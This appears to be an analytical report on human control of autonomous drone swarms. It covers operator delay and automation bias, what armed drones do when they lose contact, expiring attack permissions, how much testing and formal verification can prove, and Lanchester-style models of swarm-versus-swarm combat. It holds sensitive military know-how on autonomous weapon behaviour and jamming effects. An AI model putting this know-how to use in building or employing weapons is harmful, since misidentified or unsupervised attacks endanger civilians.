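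Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, measured the effect of communication delay. They had 21 people each steer 40 simulated robots in search of 40 targets. Participants found an average of 19.9 targets with no delay and 16.7 when commands and reports each took ten seconds to arrive. A display that predicted each robot's position raised the average to 18.9, not significantly different from the result without delay.

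The display predicted each robot's position as if its speed and direction stayed the same. That worked for robots that moved 10 m in 20 seconds, but a fast drone would cover 400 m in that time and might turn to attack. The delay in the experiment was also constant. Jamming can make the delay vary or stop the reports, and then there is no known delay for the display to correct.

### When it helps to wait

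The same experiment found that commanding a swarm too often can break it up. Walker and colleagues call the benefit of leaving the swarm alone for a while "neglect benevolence". The assumption behind fan-out is almost the opposite, that a robot performs worse the longer its operator ignores it.

The robots in the experiment measured direction imperfectly, so each followed the same order on a slightly different heading. Suppose an officer tells four drones to fly north. Two head too far left, by 30 and 10 degrees, and two head too far right, by 20 and 40 degrees. They then average their directions with their neighbours' and settle on a shared course five degrees off. If the officer sees them scatter in the first few seconds and repeats the order, each drone makes a new error and they scatter again.

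Participants who saw the robots without delay gave about 28 commands on average, while those who saw them with a delay gave about 18. The delayed group's swarms stayed better connected, apparently because people waited to see what each command had done, but this group found fewer targets.

The best moment to intervene is hard to guess. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) proved that waiting before giving a command can help in a class of simplified swarms, and showed how to calculate the best time to give it. They recommended that software assist operators, who tend to judge the timing poorly. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found that people could learn to get close to the best timing. Displays that showed how closely the robots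 agreed could improve their performance.

Patience helps an operator steer a swarm, but waiting would be dangerous if the drones were about to attack an ambulance. Verbruggen concludes that swarms may not suit tasks that require urgent decisions, including many military tasks. Designers could reduce this conflict by treating an order to hold fire differently from an order to change course. Each drone can stop attacking as soon as it receives an order to hold fire, without first coordinating with its neighbours.

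### The Patriot shootings

Supervision can fail even without a swarm, when the crew has only one aircraft to judge. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March they hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April they hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to the British inquiry, the Tornado did not answer the Patriot's electronic identification request, and the Patriot crew, who believed they were under attack, had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The battery's full communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew less about the surrounding airspace than they should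 have. They were present and could withhold fire, but they had little information to check the computer's classification against.

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its crews had been trained to trust the software. Iraq launched only nine ballistic missile attacks in the campaign, not the mass attack against which that approach might make sense, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft for every enemy missile, even a low rate of misclassification could produce more false alarms than real ones.

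Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a computer's recommendation too readily and to overlook evidence against it. Verbruggen warns of operators on "mental autopilot" who ignore doubts and conflicting evidence. Software that is right most of the time can be harder to supervise for this reason. An officer who has just approved 50 correct targets has little reason to expect that the next one will be a school bus, and looking closely at every picture will have seemed a waste of time. Tiredness, boredom and a queue of unanswered proposals make the problem worse.

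Verbruggen contrasts the Patriot with Aegis, a US naval air defence system. An Aegis commander sets rules for each mission, and someone must insert a physical key before the ship can fire. Patriot crews chose from ready-made modes, so their system reflected its designers' intentions more than the commander's. Tailored rules and a deliberate physical step seem worth copying in a swarm, but they don't prevent bad judgments. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Its computers had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. Simply teaching crews to distrust their computers would therefore be a poor remedy.

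### One order for many targets

The obvious way to supervise more drones is to give them goals instead of individual instructions. Officers already command people this way. A brigade commander tells a company to take a hill without directing each soldier. OFFSET offers some support for doing the same with robots. Both commanders said that picking vehicles one by one was tiring, and one said it left them "stuck in the mud", with no attention to spare for the larger mission. An officer who doesn't have to assign each drone has more time to notice changes, such as tanks leaving the area.

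Verbruggen expects commanders to use "playbooks", sets of ready-made tactics from which they choose during a mission. These could let commanders give orders quickly, but they have the same weakness as the Patriot's modes. Someone wrote each tactic months earlier, perhaps with open countryside in mind, and the commander may not know how it will work in a town. If the situation changes, the playbook may have no suitable tactic.

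A more serious objection is that one approval may cover targets nobody has examined. Suppose the software groups 12 vehicles as a tank column, and one of them is an ambulance. An officer who checks three at random has a 75% chance of missing it. If instead each vehicle has an independent 5% chance of being misidentified, the group has a 46% chance of containing at least one error.

Defenders of group approval can fairly reply that vehicles moving together provide evidence about one another. A reconnaissance crew that has followed a column of 12 vehicles from a military base has good reason to think they are all military, even without looking closely at each. This argument fails if the software assembled the group itself, for example from every object in the district with a confidence score above 90%. Those objects may have nothing in common except that the same program labelled them tanks,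 and a mistake in its training could cause it to mislabel many of them.

It therefore matters whether the officer is grouping drones or targets. Software that decides which of 20 drones goes to which approved target saves a lot of work and leaves the officer with most of the decisions that need judgment. But if the officer approves 20 targets with one click, nobody has judged those targets unless someone examined the group beforehand. OFFSET's success was mostly in grouping robots, so it doesn't justify approving targets in bulk.

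The officer may also get the blame when a bulk approval goes wrong. Verbruggen argues that people must remain accountable for what their weapons do, but asks whether it is fair to put that burden on an operator who is struggling to control the swarm. The law may require human judgment, but an officer with six seconds per target has little chance to exercise it. An army that wants real supervision would have to limit proposals to the number its reviewers can examine, even if some drones have to wait.

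## What should the weapons do when contact is lost, and can that be tested?

Officers can't control a drone they can't reach, however carefully they review every proposed target. What the drone does next depends on its lost-link behaviour, the response somebody programmed before launch. The *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (2023), which compares existing small drones, lists one that follows its last command until contact returns and another that flies home or lands. The first drone shows link strength as a bar but doesn't warn its user when the link gets worse.

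The choice is harder for weapons, because almost anything that makes a swarm safer after it loses contact also gives the enemy more reason to jam it.

### What a drone can do without orders

The main options for a flying drone with a warhead are these:

| Response | Military cost | Danger to civilians and friendly forces | Does the drone need to know its position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | The attack fails, but the army may get the drone back | Armed drones approach friendly troops, who may shoot at them | Yes, all the way home |
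| Land | The attack fails, and the enemy may capture the drone | It may hit someone on the way down, and it leaves explosives behind | Not to descend, but yes to reach a safe place |
| Loiter | Delay, battery use and exposure to air defences | Low until the battery runs out | Yes, or it may drift away |
| Disarm | The drone can no longer attack | Mostly from the falling drone itself | No |
| Self-destruct | The army loses the drone | Blast and fragments | Only to avoid people below |
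| Attack only targets already chosen | Low for fixed targets, higher for moving ones | People may have arrived, or friendly troops may have captured the target | Yes, unless the drone can already see the target |
| Search for new targets within limits | Lowest | Highest, since nobody checks the choice | Yes, to stay inside the permitted area |

Many civilian drones fly home when they lose contact, but *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* reports that most small drones rely on GPS alone to find their way back. A jammer that blocks both the control link and GPS therefore triggers the return and leaves these drones unable to navigate it. Even a drone that navigates by camera, with an error of only 1% of the distance flown, could be 240 m from home when its software calculates that it has arrived, after flying 12 km out and 12 km back.

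*Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) searched online threads and found that the return-home setting was the most common cause of drones flying away. Online threads are weak statistical evidence, but a hazard list for military unmanned systems published by NDIA, an American defence-industry association, also includes unsafe returns to base. Sixty armed drones flying toward friendly lines without responding to radio calls would look much like an enemy attack. The launch crew may also have left, since crews often move after firing to avoid being hit.

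Designers of civilian drones try to match the response to the failure. In *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021), a drone hovers during a brief outage and returns to base if it has lost communications for good but can still navigate. If it also can't navigate, it makes an emergency landing. As a last resort, it stops its engines and opens a parachute.

*DesCert* (2022), a paper on designing systems for certification, specifies exactly when and how a drone should respond to losing contact or GPS. After three seconds without a signal from the ground station, the drone flies to a rally point and circles there for five seconds while it tries to restore contact. If that fails, it returns to its launch site. After three seconds without GPS, it waits five seconds, then flies to its last completed waypoint using only inertial sensors and lands there. Each rule is sensible by itself,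 but a jammer may cause both failures at once, and the designer has to decide whether the drone then flies home or lands at the waypoint.

These rules are harder to apply to weapons. A fixed-wing attack drone can't hover, and a single-use one may be unable to land gently. If it comes down in a field, a farmer or a child may find its explosive charge. Armed ground vehicles have an easier option because they can stop and hold fire without knowing where they are, although the enemy may then capture them. FFI's *The European Defence Agency tested unmanned combat vehicles in Norway* describes a ten-day trial of such vehicles in February 2026, in snow and with degraded connectivity.

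Disarming can be combined with most of the other responses. The drone blocks its own warhead from exploding, then flies home, lands or circles until its battery runs out. Disarming removes the largest danger and needs no navigation. An army may prefer self-destruction because it keeps the drone and its software out of enemy hands. Army Technology lists remote self-destruct among the safety features of a reconnaissance and strike system that Sweden has bought. But a remote command can't get through a jammed link, so a drone that must destroy itself out of contact also needs an onboard trigger, such as a timer.

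When contact is lost, some aircraft, such as the one in *Stochastic High Fidelity Autonomous Fixed Wing Aircraft Flight Simulator* (2023), keep following the last objectives they received until they land or communications return. This is easy to defend when an officer has approved an attack on a fixed target, such as a radar mast, because the target will still be there in ten minutes. However, a repair crew may have arrived beside it by then.

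A tank may have moved since the drone last saw it. At 20 km/h, it could be 330 m away from that spot after one minute and 1.7 km away after five. The area the drone would have to search grows from a third of a square kilometre to almost nine, and the tank it finds may be a different one.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, discuss software that finishes an attack after the link fails separately from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement. They argue that criticisms of one type of military AI don't always apply to another. The distinction is useful, but a drone can move from the first category to the second in flight if it loses sight of its target for long enough.

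Letting the swarm search for new targets hinders the mission least but relies most on limits that people set beforehand. An area limit fails when the drone miscalculates its position, and a limit on the type of target fails when the software mistakes a tractor for a tank. A time limit is more reliable because it needs only a clock, and even a cheap quartz clock normally drifts by less than a second in an hour.

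Some targets also suit unsupervised search better than others. Quwa's *Nordic Air Defence Demonstrates Radio-Silent K100XR Drone Interceptor* describes a half-kilogram Swedish interceptor that works without a datalink by default. It hunts other drones, which have nobody on board, so the main dangers are hitting a friendly drone and dropping wreckage on someone.

A reasonable program for most attack swarms would be to hold fire, try to regain contact for a minute or two, then disarm and go home or come down. An army could make an exception for fixed targets that an officer has already approved.

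### Abort orders and permission that expires

ASDNews' *Rheinmetall Demos the FV-014 Loitering Munition System* (2026) reports that the operator of Rheinmetall's FV-014, a portable attack drone, can abort its mission if conditions change. But an abort order must reach the drone to stop the attack, and in a large swarm it will probably fail to reach at least one.

Suppose an officer sends an abort order to 100 drones, and each independently has a 95% chance of receiving it. The chance that all of them receive it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. On average, five drones miss the order and continue the attack. If the officer sent the order three times, with an independent 95% chance of receipt each time, the chance that at least one drone would miss all three would fall to about 1.2%.

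The assumption of independence fails under jamming because drones that fly close together are close to the same jammer, so they tend to lose the signal together. In an extreme case, the jammer blocks all 100 drones on 5% of occasions and none of them on the rest. Each drone still has a 95% chance of receiving the order, and the average number that continue is still five, but there is now a 5% chance that the whole swarm attacks. With independent failures, the chance of more than ten drones missing the order would be only about 1%. Repeating the order also helps much less when the drones lose the signal together.

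Under time-limited authorisation, losing contact stops an attack instead of letting it continue, because permission to attack lapses unless a person renews it. If each renewal has the same 95% chance of arriving and the officer has only one attempt, about five drones in 100 will stop when the officer wanted them to continue. If jamming blocks every renewal, all 100 will stop.

Suppose the officer can renew permission once a minute. After jamming starts, a drone with a ten-minute permission can keep attacking for nine to ten minutes, long enough to fly about 12 km at 20 metres per second. A two-minute permission shortens this to one to two minutes, but the enemy has to block only two renewals in a row to make it expire.

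A renewal does little good unless it reflects a fresh judgment. If software renews the permission whenever the link is working, a renewal shows only that the link works. Making the officer press a button is better, but an officer with 100 separate permissions to renew every ten minutes has six seconds for each. Jamming may also block the drones' reports while the officer's messages still get through. The officer could then keep renewing permission without seeing what is below the drones, so the control station should not send a renewal unless it has received a recent picture.

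The drones also have to reject forged and outdated renewals, so each message normally carries a digital signature and an expiry time. A drone can pass a renewal to neighbours that the officer can't reach, provided it keeps the original expiry time. Otherwise, a group that has lost contact could keep extending its own permission.

How much an army loses by letting jamming stop its attacks depends on the mission. If the target is a radar ten minutes away, the permission can cover the whole flight, so it won't lapse if the swarm is jammed on the way. If the swarm has to search for tanks for an hour behind enemy lines, a short permission could make the mission pointless, but an hour-long one would offer little protection.

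An army could let different permissions expire at different times. After two minutes without contact, for example, the drones might lose permission to select new targets, and after 15 minutes they might also lose permission to attack targets that an officer had approved. They could continue to scout until their batteries ran low. Jamming would then restrict the swarm in stages instead of immediately ending the mission.

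Contact may also return for only a few seconds, so the order in which the software sends and receives messages matters. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a Swedish Air Force demonstration in which the software company Scaleout cut off a computer in a laboratory. The computer kept detecting and logging objects. When the connection returned, it first sent a signal that it was working, then critical alerts and less urgent data. An armed drone should probably receive notice of any withdrawn orders before it sends any of that, and regaining contact shouldn't by itself restore its old permission.

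### What continued in DARPA's trials

DARPA's CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) took the opposite approach and had drones continue the mission without contact. In November 2018 the agency announced the results of trials at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Carlson (2018), in *DARPA tests autonomous drone swarms against communications and GPS jamming*, reports that the trials lasted three weeks and used up to six real drones and 24 simulated ones as stand-ins for strike aircraft.

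A commander directed the drones at first. Shephard Media's *CODE demos autonomy and collaboration* reports that when communications were degraded or denied, the drones kept the "mission plan intent" and continued without live human direction. They still communicated with one another and divided up the work. Carlson reports that they also found and engaged targets by themselves. A simulated air defence system guarded the targets, which included "pop-up" targets that were not in the original plan.

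The pop-up targets matter most for human control because an officer can approve a plan in advance but can't examine a target that appears after the link fails. An armed swarm that attacked such a target without further approval would be an autonomous weapon system.

The drones may have kept some contact with humans. Defense One's *The US Military's Drone Swarm Strategy Just Passed a Key Test* says they used small gaps in the jamming for short bursts of essential communication, including mission information from a commander. According to the article, such a limited link probably could not carry enough information for an informed decision.

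Rough arithmetic supports that doubt. Over a link that carries 10,000 bits a second, a 50-kilobyte picture takes 40 seconds to arrive, while a 100-byte order takes less than a tenth of a second. A brief gap in the jamming is therefore much more useful for stopping an attack than for deciding whether to approve one.

In February 2019, DARPA held the final demonstration, with six RQ-23 Tigershark aircraft and up to 14 virtual ones. The agency reports that the aircraft achieved their mission objectives with communications offline and GPS unavailable (DARPA, 2019). A team in an operations centre tracked the aircraft on a map, so the organisers evidently still knew where they were. DARPA then handed the software to the Navy, which offered to help other parts of the military use it.

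CODE is good evidence that a group of drones could finish a mission without its commander, which was the programme's purpose, but much weaker evidence that the commander would have wanted every attack. Neither Carlson nor Defense One reports how many runs the team made, how many failed or whether the drones ever engaged the wrong target.

### A Swedish drone chooses its target

A Swedish test in early 2026 used only one drone, but it carried a real explosive. Tom's Hardware reports that Scaleout's software ran on a low-cost attack drone from BAE Systems Bofors. The drone surveyed the area for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most important target, flew to it and bombed it. The mission took less than 320 seconds.

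People had narrowed the choice a good deal. They had set the drone to engage an armoured engineering vehicle, and the human-drawn map Amir mentions presumably marked where it could operate. Within those limits, the software decided which object to attack. The survey and the strike together took little more than five minutes, so the situation had little time to change.

The mission didn't need communications, but a pilot stood by to take over, so the pilot presumably had a working link. The test showed that the drone could attack without help, but not whether its safeguards would work under jamming, when nobody could intervene.

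Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how similar software worked in a strike demonstration at Karlskoga, at −18°C, which Tom's Hardware treats as a separate event. Scaleout lists the target types as a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. The software scores each detected object and continuously updates its ranking. If a higher-scoring target comes into view during the mission, the drone can switch to it without an operator.

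That flexibility is a problem when an officer has approved one particular target, because if the link fails, the drone may switch from the approved radar vehicle to something with a higher score. Designers could prevent this by freezing the list of permitted targets when contact ends. They would also need to limit how long the drone may pursue a target it can't see, because Scaleout's drone flies to the last known position and keeps looking until it detects the target again with enough confidence.

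Scaleout reports that estimated target positions settled to within one or two metres of the true ones, although heavy fog made detection difficult. It lists GPS drift as a source of error, which suggests that the drone had satellite positions for at least part of the test, so the accuracy may not hold when satellite navigation is jammed. Scaleout doesn't say how many flights it made or how many failed.

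### What 300 clean trials would prove

Suppose an army tests how often a swarm attacks after its permission has lapsed, and sees no such failure in 300 trials. If the true failure rate were 1% per trial, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The army can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate.

The true rate could be far lower, but the trials don't show that. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of clean trials, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000. One failure in the first 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%. An army that flew 1,000 missions with a failure rate of 1% would expect ten failures.

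The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the army flies 30 trials a day for ten days, and whether the swarm fails depends on the day's weather. The army then has something closer to ten trials than 300, and ten clean trials leave an upper bound of about 26%. Five flights of 60 drones are not 300 independent trials either, because a software fault or a jammer can affect all 60 drones in a flight at once.

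The army must also assume that the trials represent the conditions of actual use, which is even harder to ensure against an enemy who adapts. A flaw might appear under only one pattern of interference, which occurs by chance in one flight in 1,000. In that case, 300 trials would have a 74% chance of missing it. The army's upper bound of 1% would be correct for conditions like those in the trials, but if the enemy discovers the pattern and uses it every time, the swarm may fail every time.

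Swarms also have too many possible interactions to test them all. Sixty drones form 1,770 pairs, and each pair may or may not be in contact, so the number of combinations has more than 500 digits. Most of them probably make no practical difference, but it is hard to know beforehand which ones do. Trials with only a few drones can also understate a swarm's vulnerability, since larger swarms were more vulnerable in Yao and colleagues' simulations.

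Once the army updates the recognition software, the 300 clean trials are evidence only about the old version. The army can reuse some of that evidence if the update didn't change the part that stops attacks, but it has to show that this part is separate from the recognition software.

### Simulation and proof

Simulation makes it practical to test very large numbers of missions. A million simulated missions without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about three in a million, but only for the simulated world. If the programmers left out ice on the lenses, more runs won't reveal its effects. CODE's mixture of real and simulated drones is a reasonable compromise, because engineers can check the simulated aircraft against the real ones flying at the same time.

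Simulation is better at finding failures than at showing that none exist. A program can vary the wind, the timing of the jamming and the positions of the drones until something goes wrong. Engineers can then try to reproduce the failure with real aircraft. Even if the simulation poorly estimates how often the failure will happen, it may have found one that 300 ordinary flights would miss.

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a design obeys a rule in every case a model allows. One such rule might be that no drone may start an attack more than ten minutes after the officer last gave permission. The model needs a timer and two states, "may attack" and "hold fire". A valid renewal sets the timer to the age of the permission it carries. The timer then counts up, and at ten minutes the state changes to "hold fire".

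The rule holds at launch if the drone starts with a fresh permission. An engineer then checks whether any step the model allows can break the rule. If none can, the rule holds after any sequence of renewals, interruptions and silences, including sequences no tester has thought of. Exact triggers like the three-second limits in *DesCert* make this kind of check possible.

Permission that expires is also easier to verify. If each drone follows its own timer, the whole swarm stays within the time limit however the drones interact, so an engineer can prove the rule for one drone and apply the result to all 60. A rule that no target may be attacked twice is much harder to verify because it depends on what every drone has received from the others. If each drone can be in only ten states, 60 drones have 10⁶⁰ combinations. Mathematicians can often group these and prove something about a whole group,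 but a proof cannot supply information that separated parts of the swarm have failed to exchange.

The proof also depends on the model accurately representing the weapon. Even if a timer works perfectly, a wiring fault could still let the warhead detonate. For a geofence, an engineer can prove that the drone attacks only when its calculated position is inside the boundary, but if that position is wrong, the drone may be over a nearby village.

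A partial answer is to let complicated software fly the drone while a much simpler program monitors it and can force a safe response. *Certifying Emergency Landing* uses a continuous monitoring loop of this kind to choose among its emergency procedures. Engineers can examine a small monitor far more thoroughly than a recognition program with millions of adjustable numbers. But the monitor can't respond to a failure it doesn't detect, and NDIA's hazard list includes the problem of knowing when an unmanned system may be in an unsafe state.

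A monitor can easily check whether ten minutes have passed, but checking whether an object on camera is an ambulance is harder, because nobody has a mathematical definition of what every ambulance looks like through smoke, under snow or from 500 m up. An army can therefore have much stronger evidence that its drones will stop on time than that they will attack the right targets before then.

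## What happens when two autonomous swarms fight each other?

An army cannot test its swarm against an enemy's secret software. There is no well-documented battle between two autonomous swarms, so the evidence comes from mathematical models, games with simulated weapons and trials of defensive drones.

### Lanchester's square law

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple model of attrition during the First World War. Suppose one side has A machines, each of which destroys enemy machines at an average rate a. The other side has B machines, each with a rate b. Then the two sides shrink like this:

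dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Each side's losses depend on how many enemies are still shooting. The equations imply that aA² and bB² always fall at the same rate (2abAB), so aA² − bB² never changes. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. According to *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008), an army facing one twice its size must be four times as effective to reach a stalemate.

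If 100 drones fight 70 equally good ones to the end, the larger side finishes with √(100² − 70²), or about 71 drones, so it loses about 29 while destroying all 70.

If jamming splits the 100 into two groups of 50 that can't communicate, and the 70 meet them in turn, the 70 beat the first group and have √(70² − 50²), or about 49, left. The second group then beats those 49 and ends with about 10. The larger side still wins, but it loses 90 drones instead of 29. A swarm of 100 that fights in two halves is only as strong as 71 drones that stay together. In three equal groups it would be only as strong as about 58, and the 70 would win.

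The law describes averages, so the figure of 10 is uncertain. In a fight between 50 and 49 equal drones, each side has a nearly even chance of winning.

The law also assumes that every machine can fire at any enemy and switches to another as soon as it destroys one. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) adds the assumptions that the two forces are isolated, get no reinforcements and stay equally effective throughout. Most of these assumptions do not hold for drones.

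### Why real drones depart from the law

Many drones carry a single-use warhead. If each drone rams one enemy and both are destroyed, 100 drones against 70 leaves 30. Splitting the 100 into two groups of 50 still leaves 30, because the 70 lose 50 drones destroying the first group and their last 20 destroy 20 of the second. This is a case of Lanchester's linear law, under which a force's strength is proportional to its numbers, not to their square. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) explains that a small increase in numbers can make up for poor skill under the square law, but not under the linear one. How much a split harms a swarm therefore depends partly on its weapons, and drones that can shoot repeatedly have much more to lose from it than drones that ram.

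Attack drones aimed at something on the ground don't shoot back. In 1995, Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School published a model for a similar problem, in which ships fire missiles in salvos and the defenders stop as many as they can. If a defence can stop 70 drones at a time, 30 get through when 100 arrive together, but none do when they arrive as two groups of 50 and the defence has time to reload in between.

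Limited sensors also weaken the advantage of numbers. A drone at the back of a formation may have no enemy in view, but it still counts as firing under the square law. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a "scaling break point", beyond which extra drones add nothing or make the swarm perform worse.

Poor coordination has a similar effect. If 100 drones each pick one of 70 enemies at random, they will attack only about 53 on average and leave 17 alone.

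Decoys waste the other side's shots. If the side with 70 drones brings enough decoys to draw half of the larger side's fire for the whole fight, the larger side is half as effective and finishes with about 14 drones instead of 71. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones in one week* reports that Russia already mixes decoys called Parody with its attack drones.

More detailed models include some of this but have limits too. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) plans flight paths for a swarm engagement, then replays the engagement many times with those paths fixed, removing drones at random. The paper warns that its defender counts are results of the model, not estimates of how many drones an army would need in a real battle.

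### Live matches between swarms

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School met their first goal, flying 50 small aircraft at once, in August 2015. The school reports that they then used competition to develop better swarm behaviour, and flew ten aircraft against ten in November 2016. In their version of capture the flag, each swarm tries to land near the other's flag and "tags" enemy aircraft in the air to protect its own.

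In February 2017 the school's swarm met one from the Georgia Tech Research Institute. Georgia Tech's *Swarms of Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Test New Dogfighting Skills* (2017) calls this the first live engagement between two swarms, although it came three months after the ten-against-ten test. Each team launched ten foam-winged aircraft, but two had technical problems, so ten fought eight. The aircraft differed only in their software. They couldn't shoot, so a computer on the ground determined when one would have been in a position to attack another. People sent only high-level commands, though a safety pilot could take over any aircraft.

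The teams flew three times to compare algorithms, and people could change the software during the event. According to the Naval Postgraduate School, Georgia Tech's team wrote new code at the airfield and emailed it to colleagues in Georgia, who checked it on powerful computers and sent it back for upload. A swarm cut off by jamming would not have this help.

The biggest matches came that April, when cadets from the US Army, Navy and Air Force academies flew swarms against each other in a DARPA contest. DARPA's *Service Academies Swarm Challenge Pushes the Boundaries of Autonomous Swarm Capabilities* (2017) gives the rules and scores. The teams fought in a block of airspace 500 m on a side. In each of two 30-minute rounds, a team could use up to 25 aircraft, a mix of fixed-wing planes and quadcopters. Teams scored points for simulated hits in the air, landing on the enemy's flag, launching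 aircraft quickly and keeping them airborne.

| Match | Aircraft | Simulated hits in the air | Landings on the flag | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force v Army | 20 v 20 | 13 v 6 | 0 v 1 | 58–30 |
| Navy v Army | 20 v 25 | 16 v 8 | 5 v 3 | 70–37 |
| Navy v Air Force | 25 v 25 | 19 v 18 | 6 v 4 | 86–81 |

In the second match, the Navy's 20 aircraft scored twice as many hits as the Army's 25, even though under the square law 25 equal aircraft should beat 20 and have 15 left. The Army also had more fixed-wing aircraft, the type that made all but one of the hits. A single game between students doesn't refute a law about averages, but it suggests that tactics can outweigh a modest advantage in numbers.

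Getting into the air first also helped, according to Georgia Tech's *Student Teams Compete in Service Academies Swarm Challenge* (2017). One tactic, "Greedy Shooter", sent each aircraft after the nearest enemy without coordinating with the others, so several might chase the same one. The tactic succeeded about half the time in simulation. Another algorithm let the aircraft negotiate over targets, but the old method of flying in pairs had advantages over more complicated algorithms.

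Sixty aircraft flew in the final, including ten in reserve. They pushed the experimental network to its limits and made it harder for both teams to send commands and change tactics. Nobody reported jamming, so the traffic from two large swarms was apparently enough to weaken human control.

The matches were easier than combat in that every aircraft had information about all the others, so the swarms didn't have to find their enemies or work out who was on which side.

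### Interceptors in 2026

In February 2026, five interceptors caught five incoming drones with no human involvement, according to Fortem Technologies' *Fortem's AI-powered SkyDome Neutralizes Drone Swarm With Zero Collateral Damage* (2026). The company believes this was the first autonomous five-against-five interception in which the defenders safely captured every target. But the targets flew pre-programmed missions, so only the interceptors were reacting.

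Lockheed Martin came closer to a two-sided contest at a US Army event, which it reported in September. Its defensive drones formed a three-dimensional wall in front of an approaching swarm and reshaped the wall with little human input when the attackers moved or split. The wall remained effective after two drones temporarily lost contact. The company doesn't say how many drones took part or whether the attackers were responding to the wall or following a script.

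In US Africa Command's CURTAIN CALL system, cameras and sensors alert an operator, who decides whether to launch a "curtain" of defending drones. The command reports that the system tracked a coordinated attack by several drones in a field test and launched the defenders as soon as the operator approved (Weiler, 2026, *AFRICOM advances drone swarm defense system in second field test*). Defense Daily's *U.S. AFRICOM Experimenting With 'Zone Defense' Concept For Countering Drones* (2026) adds that the test used nine interceptors in a three-by-three arrangement. The command released no confirmed number of interceptions (DroneXL, 2026), so the test is better evidence that the system can track an attack than that it can defeat one.

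Exercises have also set armies with drones against each other. Military Times' *No sound of silence* (2026) describes one in Lithuania with nearly 1,000 personnel, in which allied forces faced drone swarms, jamming and counter-drone defences. Soldiers sometimes massed tens of drones. The article doesn't describe how much the drones coordinated themselves.

The largest body of combat evidence comes from Ukraine, where interceptor drones are beginning to play a leading role in air defence, according to Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026). Ukraine's General Staff publishes totals for all its defences, including guns, missiles and jamming:

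| Period in November 2026 | Drones launched | Stopped | Share that were jet-powered | Jet-powered drones stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 3,519 | 87% | 48% | 83% |
| 22–28 | More than 1,900 | About 83% | Nearly 60% | 77% |

The early figures come from Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Forces neutralize over 3,000 Russian attack UAVs in first ten days of November* and the later ones from UA.News. In both periods Ukraine stopped about 91% of the slower drones. The overall rate fell because Russia sent a larger share of jet-powered drones and more of those got through. Interceptor crews told the BBC that some jet-powered drones are too fast for their interceptor drones, according to UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones, but there is a severe shortage of missiles* (2026).

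These figures come from one side and don't describe two swarms fighting. Shaheds mostly fly preset routes, and Lange (2026), a commentator on defence technology, writes that Ukraine employs thousands of people to fly and operate its interceptors. The two sides react to each other mostly by changing equipment and tactics between attacks.

### Two tested systems in an untested fight

Two autonomous swarms could react to each other within seconds. Suppose a defending swarm forms a wall and always moves it in front of the attackers, while the attackers always turn towards the nearer end of the wall. Both rules pass their tests, because the wall stops attackers that fly straight and the attackers get round a wall that stays still. When the two swarms meet, the attackers turn left, the wall shifts left, the attackers turn right and the wall follows.

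The result of the fight may depend on something neither army tested, such as which swarm reacts half a second sooner or whose batteries run out first. The fight may also drift over a village that neither commander expected it to reach.

This example is conjecture. No published live test has shown two swarms locked in such a cycle, but the cycle requires only two sensible rules and a short delay.

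A moving wall of enemy drones might also cause the kind of pile-ups that Yao and colleagues found in front of fixed obstacles in simulation. Their work didn't include an opposing swarm, so it can't show how often this would happen.

Fixed rules also make a swarm vulnerable to feints. Suppose a defender has 60 single-use interceptors and always sends two at each incoming drone. The enemy sends 20 cheap decoys from the west, which use up 40 interceptors. When 30 armed drones arrive from the east, the remaining 20 interceptors can engage only ten of them, and at least 20 get through. Sending one interceptor at each target would leave enough for all 30 armed drones, but if each interceptor hits 70% of the time, about nine would still get through.

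An officer with a working link might hold back some interceptors after noticing that the drones in the west look suspiciously cheap. A jammed swarm can do this only if someone anticipated the feint and programmed a response.

Software that adapts might handle feints better, but it is harder to test. *A Scalable Reinforcement Learning Approach for Attack Allocation in Swarm to Swarm Engagement Problems* (2022) notes that earlier methods for large engagements did not account for enemies that adapt to the other swarm's actions. It proposes software that learns by trial and error and makes fewer assumptions about the enemy. Douglas, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Building Large-Scale Drone Defenses from Small-Team Strategies*, used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects strategies, to build large defences out of small-team tactics. In their simulations, this method found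 cooperative behaviour that optimising the whole team directly couldn't reliably find.

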